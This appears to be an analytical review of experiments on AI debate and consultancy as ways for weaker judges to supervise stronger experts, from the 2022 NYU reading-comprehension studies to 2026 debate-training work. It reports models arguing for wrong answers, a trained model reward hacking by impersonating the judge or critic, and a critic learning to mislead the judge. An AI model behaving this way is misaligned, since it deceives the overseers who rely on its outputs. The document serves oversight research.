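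The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds per question. They could open the whole story, but hardly anyone can read 5,000 words in that time. Some questions came with the story alone, some also with excerpts for both answers, and some with both excerpts and arguments. The excerpts helped a little, but the arguments added nothing further. On about half of the questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts and 71.7% with the excerpts and arguments. Parrish and colleagues report the other questions separately because they had chosen the incorrect answer options in a different way, but accuracy was highest with excerpts and no arguments there too.

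The time limit probably doesn't explain the result. In pilot tests, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave almost the same accuracy, and most judges in the main study answered before their time ran out. Distrust may have contributed. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped relying on them after being misled.

Parrish and colleagues warned that the result "may be specific to the chosen task set-up" and was not strong evidence against debate in general. The two writers had worked independently, so neither could point out the other's mistakes, and Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need several turns. Samuel Bowman, whose group ran the study, said in an online discussion that longer debates would probably be more forgiving, especially if the judge could influence them. Another commenter strongly suspected that debates with several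 turns could handle these questions, and said that a failure would be significant evidence about debate. These replies deserve more weight than most because the people who made them proposed a specific change before anyone had tested it.

### Adding counter-arguments

The first test of that change failed. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), new writers wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship carrying human captives. The wrong answer was that the ship wanted to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending that answer pointed out that the ship's "masters" wanted the passengers undamaged, as bounty hunters would, and the writer of the counter-argument replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

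This time the researchers tried out 32 judges and kept the better half. These 16 had up to five minutes for each judgement and could still open the story. They answered once after reading the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments, and they could abstain. Under the first bonus scheme, answering paid off if they were at least 60% sure. The researchers later raised this to 75%. These are the results of the second judgement:

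| What judges saw besides the story | Worth answering if | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts | 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Excerpts, arguments and counter-arguments | 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Excerpts | 75% sure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Excerpts, arguments and counter-arguments | 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant when abstentions were left out. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the failure, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and found that most counter-arguments answered the opposing argument. But they noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to real disagreement.

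Parrish and colleagues concluded that "debate is not a helpful format" for reading comprehension questions. That conclusion is too broad for a test with one exchange of arguments and a five-minute limit. The group was more careful in its announcement, where it remained broadly optimistic about debate, but not for this task or with such tight limits on time and discussion. The next study loosened the limits but kept the task.

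### Longer debates with judges who hadn't read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues, again including Bowman, no longer let judges see the story. They used QuALITY questions that most people get wrong after 45 seconds with the text and everyone gets right with unlimited time. Nineteen people each served as both debater and judge. Twelve were on the university's debate team and six were on the research team.

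Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then they took turns. Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge could also ask questions or demand evidence. In consultancy, the judge talked in the same way to a single adviser, who had twice the space per turn and argued for the wrong answer half the time.

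Judges competed for the best average score under this rule:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

A judge who gives the right answer a 50% probability and stops immediately scores −1. A judge who continues twice and then gives it 90% scores −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25, while one who continues twice and gives it only 10% scores about −3.4. Michael and colleagues also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

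| Format | Sessions | Judge was right | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The main result was the gap between 84% and 74% (p = 0.04). If the two formats were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. Debates were also about a third shorter.

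The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. Judges of human debates scored only slightly better than someone who says 50% and stops at once. A judge who was right 84% of the time and always reported 84% confidence would have averaged about −0.63 before the deduction for length. The real judges lost points because they were overconfident. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time.

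### What changed after 2022

| | One turn (2022) | Two turns (2022) | Longer debates (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes per judgement | Only the debaters' quotations |
| Length | One argument per side | One argument and one counter-argument per side | Until the judge stops |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | After every round |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | Debate team, researchers and one other student |
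| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | The same people as the judges |
| Judge's verdict | A choice | A choice with a confidence level, or abstaining | A probability |
| Compared with | The story alone, or with excerpts | The story with excerpts | One adviser, wrong half the time |

Of these changes, Michael and colleagues single out the open-ended length, the judge's questions, and the larger expertise gap between debaters and judge. They also mention small differences in how they chose the reading questions. A debater who may have to face another round has more reason not to lie, and a judge who can't skim the story has to rely on the debaters. The 2022 discussion had already included the prediction that longer debates and questions from the judge would help. In informal pilots, the team found that debates without a judge's questions were more confusing and often ended too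 early. But the main study made all the changes at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

They do not list the change in what debate was compared with, which may matter most. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the key excerpts. The 2023 study tested whether two opposing advisers are better than one who may be lying (consultancy). The short debates of 2022 might have beaten consultancy, and the long debates of 2023 might not have beaten excerpts alone. The researchers could have checked the second possibility fairly easily by showing new judges the debaters' quotations, which they already had, without the speeches.

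### Was the result positive?

The dispute took place in the comments under *Debate helps supervise human experts* (habryka, 2023), a forum post linking to the paper. A critic wrote that readers should treat the study as "a de-facto negative result". After looking at the data, the critic objected that the samples were small and that only one pair of the four formats differed significantly, with a p-value of 0.04. Before opening the paper, the critic had guessed that its authors would call debate promising whatever they found, and on seeing that they were academics, blamed academic publishing for this. The critic was still glad that somebody had run the study.

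The guess about motives was wrong. Another reader pointed out that some of the same researchers had published the two 2022 papers, which reported in their titles that debate doesn't help. Bowman co-wrote all three papers, and Vishakh Padmakumar co-wrote two. The group had twice published failures on these questions, which is some reason to believe it when it reports a success.

The statistical objection is better. The published percentages imply that judges were wrong in 24 of the 154 debates and 25 of the 96 consultancies. The same kind of test would give a p-value of about 0.07 if one of the wrong consultancy verdicts had been right, or about 0.06 if judges had made one more mistake in the debates. The data are consistent with a true advantage for debate of roughly zero to 21 percentage points.

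That makes it a weak positive result rather than a negative one, since debate did ten points better than consultancy, though this margin was too small to rule out luck. (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a later study with 448 sessions of each kind, also found a ten-point advantage over consultancy, on claims about COVID-19.) With GPT-4, however, debate did no better than consultancy, and the paper says so plainly.

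The data hardly support the abstract's claim that debate gets better and consultancy gets worse with more skilled debaters, meaning humans instead of GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 78% to 84% for debate and fell from 80% to 74% for consultancy, but neither change was statistically significant. This claim matters more for alignment than the headline result, because people want debate for AI systems that argue better than today's.

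### Michael's replies

Michael answered that he sincerely saw the result as positive, and that if he thought readers should take it as negative, he would have said so clearly in the paper. He also gave several reasons why even a good method might show only a small effect in such a study.

On the number of comparisons, he said that human debate against human consultancy was the primary endpoint, the comparison chosen beforehand as the main test. Four formats can be paired in six ways, and testing all six gives a fair chance of finding a difference that isn't real. A common correction for this would require a p-value below about 0.008, but a single comparison chosen in advance needs no correction.

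His account is plausible, since the whole paper focuses on that comparison, but no published plan confirms it. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 and, according to the main text, developed the consultancy baseline only in June, though an appendix mentions consultancy in earlier pilots. They could have chosen the comparison before seeing the consultancy results, but by then they had watched debates for months.

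The delay also meant that when the consultancies began, the participants were already experienced at judging debates but still had to learn how to question a lone adviser. The researchers adjusted for differences between individual judges, which gave a p-value of 0.0487, but this doesn't correct for everyone having had more practice with debate.

Michael also argued that the benefits of debate should grow with the expertise gap, which was small here because the debaters' only advantage was having read a story, which takes about half an hour. The paper had already listed the limited gap as a weakness, while crediting the improvement since 2022 to a larger gap. Both statements follow from the idea that a larger gap helps debate. If that is right, debate should have a bigger advantage on harder material, which later experiments tested.

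He is right that the experiment took a lot of work. Each human debate took about two hours of people's time, so 154 debates took around 300 hours, and the researchers also had to train and supervise the participants. That justifies the small sample, but it gives no reason to think a larger one would have produced better results for debate.

### Two judges who made no mistakes

The last part of the defence was that many of the judges' mistakes in debates were avoidable. This was in the paper before anyone criticised it. The researchers had gone through every wrong verdict and tagged it with one or more causes:

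| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side did not use the best evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side exploited a mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side did not respond to the other | 21% | 0% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | does not apply | 52% |

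Better training could plausibly reduce most of the mistakes in debates. Some of the consultancy mistakes were avoidable too, but the main problem there looks harder to fix, because a lone dishonest adviser can withhold the evidence. But the researchers knew the outcome and the format when they tagged each case, and the percentages come from only 24 and 25 sessions.

The abstract also says that mistakes by the honest debater "should go away with increased skill", but it doesn't mention that the other debater would presumably improve too. The body of the paper acknowledges this and calls for more tests.

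The paper reported that its two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them. As further evidence, a co-author revealed in the discussion that these judges were Michael and the co-author. The co-author guessed that more careful judging could raise accuracy to at least 90%.

Picking out the best judges afterwards is weak evidence, because some people will have excellent records by luck. If eight equally good judges each decided 18 debates, with an 84% chance of being right each time, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one made no mistakes. The chance of two perfect records would be only about 4%, so the NYU judges probably did differ in skill. But the two perfect records still exaggerate how good the best judges were. According to the debaters' ratings, some questions were so ambiguous or faulty that even an ideal judge might be right only about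 92.5% of the time. At that rate, the chance of getting 36 right in a row is about 6%.

Michael added that the same two judges did comparatively worse in the other formats, though on few cases. Judges chosen for their success in debates are likely to do worse elsewhere even if the formats are equally good, because their luck in debates won't carry over. A fairer check would pick the best judges from one half of the debates and count only their results in the other half. It would also use judges who hadn't designed the study, since these two knew what the team hoped to find.

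Bowman was less hopeful about easy gains. In workshop slides titled *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) described the project as an intensive effort of many months, so there "may not be much low-hanging fruit" left for accuracy on QuALITY. This is hard to reconcile with the co-author's guess. The paper had even proposed a simple remedy, making judges wait at least one more round after the first round or after changing their minds. A new batch of debates under that rule would show which view was right.

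### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

Michael told the critic that consultancy was a reasonably strong baseline, because a judge can keep questioning the adviser until satisfied. Judges caught dishonest human advisers 60% of the time. The paper presents consultancy as a worst case of the usual way to train AI assistants, in which people rate a model's answers and may reward it for sounding right. In a talk the following year, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) used the same comparison as evidence that once models are strong enough, "we really should be using debate for hard tasks". He added that the comparison covered only one subject area.

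But an ordinary assistant isn't forced to defend a wrong answer half of the time. *Open consultancy*, a later forum post, proposes letting the adviser choose which answer to defend and rewarding it for convincing the judge. The user takes the answer the adviser chooses. If true answers are usually easier to defend, an adviser that maximizes its reward will mostly choose them, even if it isn't trying to be truthful. Suppose a judge finds arguments for the truth only slightly more convincing on average, and reacts very erratically to any particular argument. This judge would often choose wrongly after hearing both sides, but an adviser that knew the averages would pick the truth every time. The post gives a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY, and recommends that researchers use it as the baseline.

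One of the NYU researchers replied that nobody should use an adviser that is wrong half the time in practice, and that it was meant for measurement. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can reach 90% accuracy by always agreeing, and the experiment would show little about supervision. The researcher also noted that debaters could choose their answers too, so a fair test would compare open consultancy with an equally open form of debate. The 2023 paper had already made the first point, explaining that the even split between right and wrong answers makes the two formats comparable. That is a good reason to use consultancy to study how debate works, but someone choosing a way to supervise an AI system still needs to know how debate compares with open consultancy.

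Another weakness of consultancy as a baseline is that it removes both the other side's evidence and the chance for each side to refute the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated the two, using AI models as both debaters and judge. The judge was right 68% of the time with a single adviser, 75% with two advisers who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and 77% with a debate. The judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, which left no room for rebuttal, as after two-turn debates.

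Most of debate's advantage in that experiment therefore came from showing the judge both sides. Refutation, which Irving and colleagues had given as a main reason to expect debate to work, seems to have added little. The debaters were fairly weak AIs, and skilled people may refute each other better. However, the NYU judges rated even the human debaters only 2.5 out of 5 for how well they engaged with each other's arguments. The 2023 study had no condition with two separate advisers, so its ten-point gap could have come entirely from hearing both sides.

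## Whether stronger debaters and wider expertise gaps helped

The NYU group predicted that greater skill would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate, and that debate would help more as the expertise gap widened. Its data were too limited to settle either prediction. Several groups have since tested them, mostly with AI models as debaters and often with a weaker model as the judge.

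The prediction about consultancy was the safer one, because arithmetic guarantees it in the long run. Suppose the adviser is right half the time, and the judge sides with it in a share a of the cases where it is right and a share b of those where it is wrong. Then

accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

An adviser who persuades the judge 90% of the time when right and 40% when wrong leaves the judge with 75% accuracy. If practice raises those figures to 98% and 80%, the judge's accuracy falls to 59%. If the adviser always persuades the judge, accuracy is exactly 50%. In debate, by contrast, both sides improve together, which could make the judge more or less accurate, so the prediction about debate was the one at real risk of being wrong.

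### Persuasive models with a story to quote

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the NYU set-up, in which only the debaters can read the story, with AI models as the debaters and the judge. To vary the debaters' skill, they used several models and a technique called best-of-N, in which a model writes N versions of an argument and a second model keeps the one it rates most persuasive. The second model had no access to the story, so it couldn't check which version was true.

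The study ranked 20 debaters with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Higher-rated debaters gained a bigger advantage from defending the right answer. As predicted, the AI judge was more accurate when two copies of a higher-rated model debated each other, but less accurate in consultancy when the adviser was more persuasive.

Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters instead of only selecting good arguments. A small Llama 3 model debated copies of itself and was rewarded according to how confident the judge was in its side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on verdicts from earlier experiments, because the ordinary version sided with an untrained lone adviser 72% of the time. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, a small gain but very unlikely to be due to chance. They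 report that an earlier training project at Anthropic had found no significant gain. They found no upward trend for consultancy, a weaker result than the fall Khan and colleagues had measured.

In both studies, the debaters were experts only because they had the text. Khan and colleagues admit that without checked quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer was right.

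### Debaters who have only better reasoning

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine datasets, using 128 questions from each. In three of them, the debaters had the advantage of an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and questions about images, the debaters and the judge had the same information. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones.

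Debate beat consultancy throughout. But the team also had the judges answer without help, which is the baseline that matters when deciding whether to hold a debate at all. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate beat this baseline for every judge except the weakest, though giving the judge the article worked better still. On the text-only tasks without a hidden article, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage and Gemini Pro 1.0 no statistically significant advantage. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and of Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself.

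Debater skill also mattered less than in the earlier study. Stronger debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate when the article was hidden from the judge, but made little visible difference on the other text tasks. Picking the best of four arguments raised the debaters' ratings without significantly raising the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues called this "mildly negative" for debate as a training method.

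The 2024 experiments are also relevant to the proposal to let a lone adviser choose its own side. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate with this adviser than in a debate where one debater chose its side, because the adviser picked the right answer 88% of the time. But when the chosen answer was wrong, judges caught the mistake far more often in debate. An overseer who mostly wants right answers from a usually honest model might therefore prefer the adviser, while one who wants to catch the exceptions has a reason to add the second debater.

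A later experiment tested each side's skill separately. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 propose answers to 28 coding, puzzle and formal mathematics problems, with or without a critic, and then selected the arguments that did best with a weaker judge. With no critic, selecting harder for the judge's approval lowered accuracy on the coding problems, as people expect with a lone adviser, but raised it by about 20 points on the puzzles. Adding a critic generally helped. Making the critic more persuasive, by taking the best of ten critiques, made no measurable difference. The group says its method could have missed a small effect, and it used few problems.

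### People as judges

Khan and colleagues also tested 21 human judges, whom they had trained and selected over several weeks. These judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% with only the question and the two answers. In the NYU study the year before, debate between GPT-4 models had done no better than consultancy. The improvement fits the prediction about skill, but the judges and the rules had also changed. Khan and colleagues measured the effect of the debaters' skill only with AI judges.

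Letting the human judges ask questions did not change their accuracy in debate, although the NYU group had listed such questions among the likely reasons for its success. When judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the honest side had made a weak argument, often by choosing a poor quotation. Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters were limiting accuracy, the same reply that had been given before debaters improved.

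In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which Michael co-authored, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream views and half were sceptics. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference sources. The paper reports that debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% to 60.0%). Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views but only 4.7 for sceptics, and the smaller difference could be due to chance. When judges began with the right answer and a lone adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% still had it right at the end.

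*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of people judging a strong model that has no text hidden from them. The 507 participants judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aviation, and the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

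That is encouraging, but the debate group had started below chance, and a group at 41% would move up towards 50% by guessing. Judging by the percentages, 53 of the 92 people were right after the debate, and 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, which had 324 people in total, about 48% were right beforehand and 59% afterwards, which is much harder to explain by guessing. The final difference of about nine points between the main debate group and the consultancy group could be due to chance in groups of that size.

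None of these experiments varied the strength of the AI debaters while people judged. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) offers a hint from consultancy, where people talked with a single persuader. AI persuaders were more convincing than human ones, but arguing for the truth helped them less than it helped the humans. The paper suggests that the advantage of truth may shrink as models get more persuasive, though it also considers other explanations, such as models being more persuasive for positions they already favour.

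### What an AI judge can stand in for

Most of the evidence about skill depends on AI judges, whose results are an unreliable guide to how people would do. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges debates on the same topics. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (not quite a significant change), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models knew many of the answers before they read anything, so they had less to learn from a debate than the human participants did.

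AI judges can do worse or better than people. Khan and colleagues' human judges outperformed their AI judges, but on the COVID-19 claims, AI judges imitating particular people scored 78.5%, higher than the people themselves. A lack of improvement with an AI judge may therefore be due to a poor judge. Kenton and colleagues suggested this in 2024, noting that developers train models to answer questions, not to weigh debates. A good result with an AI judge also doesn't establish that people would benefit. Training debaters against the judge makes the problem worse, because they may learn tricks that work on one model but not on a person, or the reverse.

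### Does a wider gap help?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on coding problems and visual puzzles. The judge saw the problem and one model's proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. A critic could agree or disagree with the answer. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the same model defended its own answer. The last column below shows the change in a 0-to-100 score that weights verdicts on correct and incorrect answers equally.

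| Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Effect of adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |

The pair with the narrowest gap, at the bottom of the table, gained as much as the pair with the widest, at the top, so benefits did not simply grow with the gap. (With a simpler prompt, the narrowest-gap pair gained 7.3.) Elasky and colleagues found that two other things were associated with success. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections rather than just summarise them. They call this a hypothesis because it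 rests on five pairs. In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), they added mathematics and wrote that the judge has to be above a certain level of capability.

That fits the 2024 results, in which the weakest judge gained nothing even with a hidden article. A wider gap gives the debaters more to tell the judge, but a judge too weak to check what they say may get no benefit from it or be misled. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Engels and others of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but every method's success rate fell as the gap widened. Michael's prediction concerned debate's advantage over other methods, which could grow even while debate fails more often. Those failures would still matter to anyone relying on debate to supervise a very capable system.

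### Training debaters against a weaker judge

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues named training the debaters as the most immediate next step. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did this with a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which it trained on competition mathematics with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the model's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution. In the debate version, a critic attacked the solution before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the share of votes that rejected it. The same model learned both roles, and the team used the correct answers only to measure progress.

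Without the critic, the model learned to hack the reward by winning votes without being right. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or the critic. The judge approved more and more solutions while fewer were correct. This result fits the consultancy prediction in a realistic setting, although accuracy rose before it fell.

With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solutions stayed accurate. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, a modest gain over the baseline's 72.6%, while a model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the gain, because a developer who lacks the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. Letting the first model reply to the critic helped only when the team weakened the judge, which gives some support to the idea that weaker judges need debate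 more.

But the team had to limit the critic's word count. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which the judge mistook for substance. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless developers add such restrictions. They mention a concurrent experiment in which the solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to mislead the judge. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, examine misaligned incentives in a trained version of the prover-estimator game.

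A side experiment bears directly on the NYU group's reply that the honest side's mistakes should disappear with skill. The team trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. Getting a weaker judge to accept the truth is evidently a different skill from knowing it, and was much harder to learn here.

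### Was "better debaters will fix it" a fair reply?

| Prediction | AI judge, debaters have a hidden text | AI judge, everyone has the same information | Human judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better debaters make debate more accurate | Confirmed | Mixed | Untested since the inconclusive 2023 data |
| Better advisers make consultancy less accurate | Mixed: one fall, one flat result | Mixed | Untested since the inconclusive 2023 data |
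| Debate helps more as the gap widens | Mixed | Mixed | Untested |

The reply was fair in 2023. Its proponents predicted which way accuracy should move in each format, so a critic could have shown the prediction to be wrong, and some of the proponents helped test it. Bowman worked on the study by Khan and colleagues, while Michael worked on the one by Arnesen and colleagues with David Rein, another of the NYU researchers. The first tests used the same kind of reading questions that had prompted the reply, and the results largely matched the prediction.

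Blaming weak debaters has become less convincing as a general answer to disappointing results. When debaters have no text hidden from the judge, making them more persuasive has sometimes changed nothing, and the 2026 training experiment worked only with a cap on the critic's persuasion. A defender who now gives this answer should say which skill the debaters lack, because getting better at finding errors can conflict with getting better at swaying the judge.

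The missing experiment is no longer hard to run. Researchers could take claims like those used by Carro and colleagues, have several generations of models argue them both in debates and alone, and assign people at random to judge the arguments. If accuracy rose with the strength of the debaters and fell with the strength of the lone advisers, the original prediction, which was about human judges, would finally have evidence from human judges to support it.
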